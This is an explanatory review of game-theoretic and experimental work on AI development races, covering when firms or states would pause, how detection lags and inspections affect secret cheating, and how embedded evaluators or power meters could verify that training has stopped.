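The cutoffs depend on how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing from speed 1 to speed 0.5. Slowing down alone lowers the growth rate of its profits by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 because the rival takes customers from it more slowly, which leaves a net loss of 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 is enough to justify slowing down together but not alone, so the middle region is a stag hunt played over time.

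When safety research is faster, a developer gives up less by pausing. At g = 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the effect is weaker, because faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous. Racing can then remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

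### A leader that slows down alone

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. The leader earns about 35% more than the rival. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader is safe, but its profits do not grow because the rival's progress cancels the gain from its own. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, so pacing has kept it safe only for that short period.

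The profits from that period are worth 0.150. Discounting reduces the value of everything afterwards to 55%, so a later race is worth 0.55 × 0.345, or 0.189. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once. But if the rival paces when it catches up, the total is about 0.370. The leader risks losing 1.5% for a chance to gain 7%, so slowing down is worth it if the rival is more than 17% likely to pace.

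The same calculation for other leads shows how quickly this changes:

| Leader's lead | Its profits compared with the rival's | How likely the rival must be to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 times | 7% |
| 0.10 | 1.3 times | 17% |
| 0.20 | 1.8 times | 48% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 times | 73% |

With a lead of more than about 0.29, the leader does better to race than to slow down at once, even if it is sure that the rival would pace. A leader therefore loses least by trying a pause when the race is close, which is also when the teams in Armstrong's model cut the most corners. Unlike those teams, this leader can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival has not slowed down.

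### The threat to resume racing

Once both firms are pacing, each may be tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a permanent race can prevent this. Both firms pace as long as neither has broken the pattern, and both race forever if either does. If a firm speeds up, its future is then worth 0.345 instead of 0.40.

The threat to race is credible if a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race too, which is true as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff of 1.0. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, a firm can credibly promise to pace and threaten to race. Above 1.0, the threat is no longer credible, but the firms don't need it because each would slow down anyway.

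This assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Slower detection weakens the threat, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, examines how quickly rivals learn of each other's progress. It is also assumed that the firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and that it will keep advancing at the same speed during a pause, but real developers know neither. If safety research needs frontier models to study, a full pause might slow that research and so be worth less.

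If the firms are patient enough and the hazard is fairly low, both can earn more by taking turns than by pacing, with one firm developing while the other holds back. Each accepts the other's turn because its own will come. From outside, this would look like a series of one-sided pauses.

### Models with a single decision

In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, two states each make one choice, to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, the risk of disaster is 15%, a figure that draws on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster is a loss of C on the same scale. The leading state is more likely to win, but the outcome depends partly on luck. When uncertainty is low, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time.

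Their formulas give the smallest C at which each state would pause. The figures below are for a race in which the winner takes everything:

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
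| 88% | Always | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two developers are equally matched, a joint pause is stable when a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but neither would pause alone unless a disaster were nearly nine times as bad. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

A leader has much less to lose by pausing than a laggard does. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader's restraint raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the laggard takes the 15% risk of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader becomes less willing to slow down as its lead grows, because it earns money from that lead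 every day. In the moratorium model, only the final result counts, and a large lead makes a safe win likely even at a slower pace.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, offers an even simpler model. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If just one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is more than c, and a stag hunt if it is less. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is c = 2.

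However large c is, neither country would stop alone. If one accelerates, both suffer the full loss, so the other might as well accelerate too and have an equal chance of coming first. Roussel and colleagues allow for a pause by one side because, in their model, the danger depends on which state wins. If the state that paused still wins, it prevents the disaster.

RAND's model also has a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. This example uses the payoffs above but sets c to 1, which makes a single decision a prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.2 in any round in which AGI does not arrive. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the first round of cheating gains 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. The cheat then loses 1, because AGI will now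 arrive in its dangerous form, so cheating does not pay. If the chance is 70%, the gain is 1.46 and cheating does pay. Cheating starts to pay when the chance exceeds about 44%.

The threat to resume racing deters little when AGI seems close, because a developer that breaks the pause may win before its rivals resume. This problem doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the race has no end. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether AI progress keeps bringing gradual gains or has one decisive step.

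### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

The most pessimistic model, from Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats launching AGI like a financial option, which its owner can use now or keep for later. Tan concludes that both sides will launch too early, even if the potential disaster is more severe.

An earlier draft, *The Suicide Region*, sets out the algebra. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of launching it, D the cost of a disaster and π the chance that the launch is safe. If the winner takes everything, the side that launches can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other side can expect −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a side compares launching with letting its rival launch, and the side launches as soon as V is more than I/π.

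Suppose π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 50. A side launches once V is above 1.25, but the launch has a positive expected value only if V is above 13.75. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If D is 500, a side still launches once V is above 1.25, but the expected value is positive only if V is above about 126.

The cancellation happens only if the rival is sure to launch. If V is 10 and D is 50, launching is worth −3 and letting the rival launch is worth −10, but if both wait, neither loses anything yet. So launching is the better choice only if the rival is more than 30% likely to launch immediately. If D is 500, that threshold rises to 93%. A worse disaster therefore deters launching, as long as each side thinks the other might wait. Waiting also makes a later launch safer in Tan's model, because safety improves with research time.

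Tan explains the disagreement with RAND by saying that the RAND study describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while in Tan's model the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also in the middle of a race, and they can stop. The important difference is whether each side can see the other hold back and respond in time.

A more robust part of Tan's argument concerns developers who think they are safer than their rivals. If a developer believes its own launch has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, launching first has an added benefit of 0.1 × D, which is 5 if D is 50 and 50 if D is 500. The developers most afraid of a disaster may then be the keenest to launch first. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified their projects this way. The argument holds even if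 the rival might not launch at once, as long as it will launch eventually and a pause will not make it more careful.

Tan expects little from voluntary pauses, because they don't change the prize or the penalties. One proposed remedy is to make whoever launches liable for up to twice the shared loss, although nobody could collect the money after an existential disaster. Another is to share the prize, since neither side would gain by being first if both were sure to get half. Tan thinks that inspections would reduce the pressure to race early on, when they could show that a rival was years away. Near the end they might increase it, because a side that learns it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system in desperation.

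### Should the laggard pause first?

*Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, a LessWrong post, argues that a developer certain to lose the race should stop first and make sure the leader knows it has stopped. With nobody chasing it, the leader can then stop too and work on safety. If the trailing developer starts again, the leader will also restart.

A lagging developer should pause if four conditions hold. It cannot catch up at current speeds. The leader will not slow down enough out of caution to let it overtake. The laggard would rather lose to the leader than have an AI take over. Finally, whoever first crosses some threshold of capability gains control of the world, so a close second gains nothing. The leader should pause in response if it would notice the laggard restarting, could still stay ahead, and does not expect a breakthrough that would change who is ahead. The laggard need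 not expect a response, since even a small chance that the leader will pause is better than none if the laggard has nothing to lose.

Real laggards usually have something to lose by stopping. Suppose the risk of disaster is 30%, a pause by the leader would cut it to 20%, and there is a 20% chance that the leader would pause in response to the laggard. By stopping, the laggard reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. If a safe win is worth 10 to the laggard, a safe loss −10 and a disaster −200, the laggard should stop if its chance of winning a safe race is below 27%. If a disaster is worth −50 instead, the laggard should stop only if that chance is below 6%.

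In other models the laggard should not pause, because one of the four conditions is missing or the leader cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard earns more with every step forward, even in second place, and knows that the leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is catching up quickly. In the moratorium model the two states choose at the same time, so a laggard cannot persuade the leader to stop by stopping first.

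The post warns against trying to create the conditions it describes. Racing harder would make the laggard's position more hopeless, but it would also make the world more dangerous if the laggard kept racing. The safer measures are better information about the laggard, limits on its ability to catch up (such as chip restrictions), and a leader that others trust to treat them well after it wins.

### People in a simulated race

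Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when acting safely slows them down. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe.

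The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or if the players tied, they got 50 each. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

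The expected length was nine rounds. A player who makes the same choice throughout can expect these points against an opponent who does likewise:

| Player's choice, opponent's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, two players who stay Safe do far better than two who do not.

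Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In their theoretical model, at its main settings, Unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% between the two groups.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. The clearest was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when they excluded players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe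 against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with their lead.

Imitation strengthens the case for a leading developer to pause, because that case depends on the rival slowing down too. It also means that one unsafe move can set off others. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that the results do not establish cause and effect. The game also leaves out the risk that one developer's setback harms the others, which most of the theory depends on. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner, so a player's only reason to fear an opponent's recklessness is that it might help the opponent win. Players also could not stop altogether, because even Safe play moved them forward at two-thirds of full speed.

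### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven AI language models through the same game, playing against copies of themselves. Most were the small, cheap versions of their families. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds varied enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
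| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Players differed in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. GPT-5-nano was cautious nearly everywhere. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns, human players appeared in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was a weak predictor for both nano models.

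A model can also make plausible moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this by asking 685 questions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Giving players a card with the current round's arithmetic raised Unsafe play from 52% to 61%, even though the card changed nothing about the game.

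Instructions mattered much more. The researchers described each company's chief executive to the model, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. They tested five of the seven models this way, and moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

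## Hidden progress and the time it takes to notice a rival's move

Players in the race experiments saw their opponent's choice at the end of every round, and many responded with the same choice. AI developers usually see less, because a company can train a model for months before outsiders hear of it, and can stop training without anyone noticing. The detection lag is the time between a rival's move and others learning of it. A long lag lets a company that cheats get ahead before anyone responds. It also makes a company that really has stopped wait longer for its rivals to follow.

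### Breaking a pause in secret

In the pacing equilibrium described earlier, each firm keeps to a safe speed because its rival would otherwise start racing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if firms keep new models internal for a fixed lag L before deploying them. A model earns money, adds to the risk of disaster and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, where g is the speed at which safety and the honest rival advance. It keeps that lead afterward because both firms then race at the same speed.

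Take the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3), but with a constant hazard rate of 0.8 whenever the leading firm is above the safety threshold. If both firms pace forever, each can expect 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current profit. The cheat's payoff has two parts:

- For L units of time, its products improve at full speed and its rival's at half speed, so its profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting takes off 3 and the risk of disaster another 0.8, so the value of those profits shrinks at a rate of 2.3. This period is worth (1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3.
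- After that both firms race. Profits grow at a rate of only 1, their value shrinks at a rate of 2.8, and everything still to come is worth e^(−2.3L)/2.8.

The sum is 0.357 if the rival responds at once and approaches 0.435 if it never finds out. It equals 0.4 when e^(−2.3L) is 0.448, which gives a lag L of about 0.35, the cutoff Fudenberg and Koh call L*. With a longer lag, cheating is worthwhile and joint pacing collapses. At L*, the cheater would end up 0.175 ahead, with profits about 1.7 times its rival's.

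The same calculation for other hazard rates gives these cutoffs:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

Hidden progress undermines pacing only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, where the danger is real but not great enough by itself to slow a firm down. Below 0.5, pacing fails no matter how quickly firms notice each other's moves, and at 1.0 or above it holds no matter how long they take.

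These lags are hard to convert into months. If the unit of time is a year, L* is about four months and joint racing multiplies profits by 2.7 a year. That growth is fast but conceivable for an AI company; the firms' extreme impatience is harder to believe. If the unit is ten years, the discount rate is a more ordinary 30% a year and L* is three and a half years, but profits grow by only about 10% a year.

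The model also treats a hidden system as harmless until the firm deploys it. But a company that uses an unreleased system to write code or run experiments is already exposed to some of its dangers. If a disaster at that company would hurt everyone, its rival shares a risk it does not know about.

### Noticing that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop at full speed until each decides to stop permanently. The danger comes only from development, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built.

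If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past a fixed ceiling. This is the point where the hazard rate reaches the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by advancing while its rival stood still. A firm left alone in the race at that point would stop. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping first, because its rival will see this and stop too. Suppose progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5, while the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The hazard rate reaches 0.5 after about 2.3 units of time, and with these numbers both firms stop then in every equilibrium.

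Suppose that news of a stop arrives randomly at an average rate ω, so the mean lag is 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news getting out. Until its rival hears the news, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger the rival is creating. If the news is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first. If profits grow exponentially and the hazard λ is constant and greater than α, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when ω is below rα/(λ − α + β).

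For r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this threshold is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means a mean lag of 15 units of time. Racing forever is then worth 1.18 times current profit, while a stop by both firms is worth 10. Stopping first, against a rival that races until it hears the news, is worth:

| Mean lag | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 1.07 |

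Fifteen units is a long lag because a race at this hazard lasts only one unit on average before disaster. If a firm stops first, the chance that its rival learns of it before disaster is 1 in 16. The firm is still willing to stop because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race. The result depends heavily on patience. If r is 1 instead of 0.1, the longest tolerable lag falls from 15 units to 1.5.

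When news is slow, the firms can end up racing endlessly, but there are also equilibria in which both stop. When news is faster than the threshold, both firms stop in every equilibrium in this example. Each would rather stop second, so they may overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as news gets faster. With faster news, a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which can matter if the rival might be one that never stops.

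A company that pauses in the hope that others will follow has a strong interest in letting them see the pause. The Tech Trenches complaint that nobody could observe Anthropic's delay points to a practical weakness, because rivals cannot respond to a pause they cannot confirm.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

An older result seems to favour secrecy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, the first version of the model of careless teams described earlier, compared races in which teams knew more or less about each other's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, and each thinks that losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and 2, and taking full care costs 1 unit on the same scale. Their formulas give these risks:

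| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everybody's | 42% |

A fully informed leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, its care level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%, while a lead of 1 or more lets it be completely careful. A team that doesn't know its position in the race gains too little from taking less care to justify the added danger.

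Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge in this model. If the teams are half as hostile and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capability, including its own, but a real developer is unlikely to know so little about itself.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its margin. In the newer model, the chance of winning depends on the margin and on how decisive the race is. A margin of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance when it is 10.

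Emery-Xu and colleagues largely reverse the older result, finding that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. The first effect is stronger in their analysis unless the race is highly decisive. They cite the Manhattan Project, which continued partly because the United States did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

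These two models are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's because they concern a different kind of information. In both, each side chooses its level of care only once, so all it can learn about a rival is how close the contest is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what a rival has done and can still react. One could consistently want developers to find out quickly whether a rival has stopped, but to know less about who is ahead when a small lead would be decisive. For example, an inspector could confirm that no large training run was under way without describing the company's best model.

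The separation cannot be complete. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy about capabilities can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Also, the closer a violator already is, the sooner others must discover the violation.

### How soon others must find out

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have both paused, where the follower is six months behind and secretly restarts. By its estimate, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, twice its original lag, because at first it gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and it has less left to absorb as it gets closer. To stay ahead, the leader has to detect the violation and restart its own programme within those 12 months.

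The time available to detect a secret sprint shrinks as the pause goes on. Neither country is improving its models, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's example. A follower that starts sprinting a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months from the outset.

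Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if the other side finds out and resumes the race. If q is the chance of discovery in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, which is less than 2.5 once q is above 32%. If the other side has 12 months to discover a violation, inspections could take as long as 31 months on average to find one and still reach that figure.

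Such weak inspections are cheap, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. As the deadline shortens, the two sides have to pay for more inspections to deter cheating equally well. At the price Gan assumes, the inspections cost more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. At half that price, this happens after almost 32 months.

Gan's starting points come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the payoffs are illustrative. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only the end of the race matters, the deadline for noticing a violation is much less strict.

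### How long models stay internal, and who can look

Companies seldom say when they finished training a model, so outsiders usually cannot measure the gap between training and release. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model seven months later, in March 2023. Training also takes time, so a rival that waited for the release would learn of the run more than seven months after it began. Under Gan's figures, a seven-month delay alone would be too long by the end of the second year of a pause.

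Outside evaluators can see models much earlier than the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning. The assessment period ended on 16 March, but the report came out on 19 May, which left a detection lag of nine weeks for the public.

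Other reviews in 2026 had different terms. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, the company shared five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). OpenAI controlled publication more tightly. METR (2026) reported that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

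In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

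Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag. In their model, with a hazard of 0.8 and a lag of 0.5, cheating is worth 0.410, slightly more than the 0.4 from pacing. If evaluators cut the lag to 0.1, that falls to 0.373. But this works only if the rival learns what the evaluators have seen. A reporting delay that protects a trade secret could also hold back the news that training has resumed, and a cheat may need only a few months.

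A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to let its evaluators say immediately whether a particular run has stopped or restarted. Doing so would reveal little about its methods. The rule would help most if every serious competitor accepted it, since a company that can see only some of its rivals may still fear the others.

### Proving that training has stopped

Evaluators inside a company depend on its cooperation, so governments may want evidence they can get without it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists several possible sources. Chips could log their own activity, network devices could record the data passing between chips, and inspectors could interview staff or rely on whistleblowers. All of these require some trust in the operator's hardware or employees, which a power meter outside the operator's control avoids.

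The meter works because power use during large training runs rises and falls in a regular cycle. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. Serving customers also makes power use rise and fall, but not at regular intervals. In practice, the training cycle speeds up and slows down as hardware overheats or a single chip delays the rest, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a signal whose frequency drifts.

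In simulations, the method identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take only two readings a second. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required roughly two to three and a half times as much computing power to get the same result.

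False alarms remain a problem even at those rates. A 1% rate for each five-minute reading would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. The day-long test has a rate of 0.1%, so inspectors who ran it daily at 100 honest sites could expect about 37 a year. Other work with a regular cycle can set off the meter. Kimpson and colleagues have yet to test the method on a real data centre with many chips, and meters cannot help with data centres that inspectors do not know about.

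A pause on training usually leaves a company's existing models in service, and it may allow small or narrow training runs. Inspectors then have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work on chips that run constantly. Operators can make this easier by declaring what their chips are running. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), an inspector who can repeat the declared work can set a much tighter upper bound on the amount of secret computing. But repeating the work may require access to models and data that the operator has good reason to protect.

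If neither side trusts such methods, a country could use the last resort suggested in *The Closing Window* (2026), which is to switch off or disconnect its chips and let a rival's inspectors check them. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off or disconnected much more easily than they can confirm what running chips are doing. But this would end the income from serving customers, so a company or country that could afford to stop training might still refuse to pause on those terms.

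### What secrecy protects

The risk of theft is the strongest reason to keep outsiders away. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. These findings are the recollections of the people who ran the games, and players may steal more readily when nothing real is at stake. Still, they support both sides of the argument, because players had good reasons to hide their work and to want inspections.

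Arms control has long had this difficulty. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan's monitoring costs cover only the resources spent on inspections, not this danger.

In a simplified version of Gan's model, suppose again that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. If inspections leaked enough to double the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's methods, it would need only about eight months. The inspections would then have to reveal a violation almost four months sooner just to offset the leak.

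Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A leak that helps a competitor catch up cuts a firm's profits for as long as the competitor keeps the advantage. A developer that shares information when its rivals don't takes this risk without learning anything about them in return. Power readings reveal far less than internal documents, so they are easier to share, but they cannot show how capable a company's existing models are or what it plans to train next.

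## What a reputation for unpredictability gains and costs

Power meters and embedded evaluators can show what a rival is doing now, but not how it will respond to someone else's next move. Some leaders deliberately make their responses hard to predict, hoping that others will give way for fear of what they might do. This works less often than its admirers believe. It has another drawback in an AI race, because a developer that looks reckless enough to win a confrontation also looks as if it would never join a pause.

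### Why looking reckless can pay

*Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, by the political scientists Seitz and Talmadge (2025), argues against the "madman theory" after explaining it with a game of chicken between a large car and a small one. The driver of the large car has less to fear from a collision and ought to win. But if the driver of the small car is too drunk to care, the sober driver has to swerve.

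The sober driver does not have to be sure that the other driver is drunk to have reason to swerve. With the payoffs given earlier for an AI race that is a game of chicken, a developer should give way if it thinks its rival is more than 22.5% likely to race.

Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that threats work badly on people who cannot weigh consequences, such as small children. In 1959 the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture on the political uses of madness. According to an article on Tufts University's website, neither man recommended the tactic to an American president or expected it to work well for long.

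A small suspicion of madness can greatly help someone who faces many opponents in turn. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) explains why. In a simple case, a chain of shops faces one possible competitor in each town. A competitor gains 0.5 if it opens and the chain tolerates it, and loses 0.5 if the chain starts a price war. Price wars cost an ordinary chain money, so it would not fight in the last town. But competitors think there is a 1% chance that the chain is "crazy" and always fights. This gives an ordinary chain a reason to fight early, because tolerating one competitor would reveal that it is ordinary and bring in all the others.

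Competitors expect this and stay out as long as the suspicion is greater than 0.5 to the power of the number of towns left. If the suspicion is 1%, they stay out while at least seven towns are left, because 0.5⁷ is just below 1% and 0.5⁶ is above it. So the first four of ten competitors stay out, or the first 94 of a hundred. During that time the chain never has to fight, and nobody finds out whether it is crazy.

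In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors lose nothing by staying out, but an AI developer shares in any disaster its rival causes, whether or not it competes. If the race is a stag hunt, suspecting that the rival is a never-stop type also makes the developer less willing to stop, so looking reckless leads to a race rather than a concession. The economist Sandeep Baliga draws a similar distinction in Kellogg Insight between games of deterrence and games of escalation, which call for different responses. He mostly rejects the madman theory and reads Schelling as favouring consistency.

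### When each firm thinks the other may never stop

In one version of the race in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may be a never-stop type. Each firm knows its own type, and both assign the same probability to their rival being willing to stop. As before, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard rate is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. News that a firm has stopped arrives at an average rate of 0.5, so the mean lag is two units of time.

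A firm has four main options. Their values, as multiples of its current profit, are:

| What the firm does | Rival is willing to stop | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on a date when a willing rival also stops | 10 | 0.74 |
| Lets that date pass and races until it hears that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, and a willing rival follows on hearing of it | 3.24 | 0.74 |
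| Races forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 |

A safe future is worth 1/0.1 = 10. If a firm stops while its rival never stops, discounting, the hazard and the rival's progress together reduce the value of the firm's profits at a rate of 1.35, so those profits are worth 1/1.35 = 0.74.

The values of 5.45 and 3.24 include the chance that news arrives before a disaster. Per unit of time, a firm earns a profit of 1, and news that secures a future worth 10 arrives at a rate of 0.5, giving an expected stream of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. For a firm that stops first, this stream shrinks at a rate of 1.35 + 0.5, so it is worth 6/1.85 = 3.24. A firm that races while it waits for proof gains from its own progress and loses nothing to a rival that has stopped. Its stream shrinks at a rate of only 0.1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5, so it is worth 6/1.1 = 5.45.

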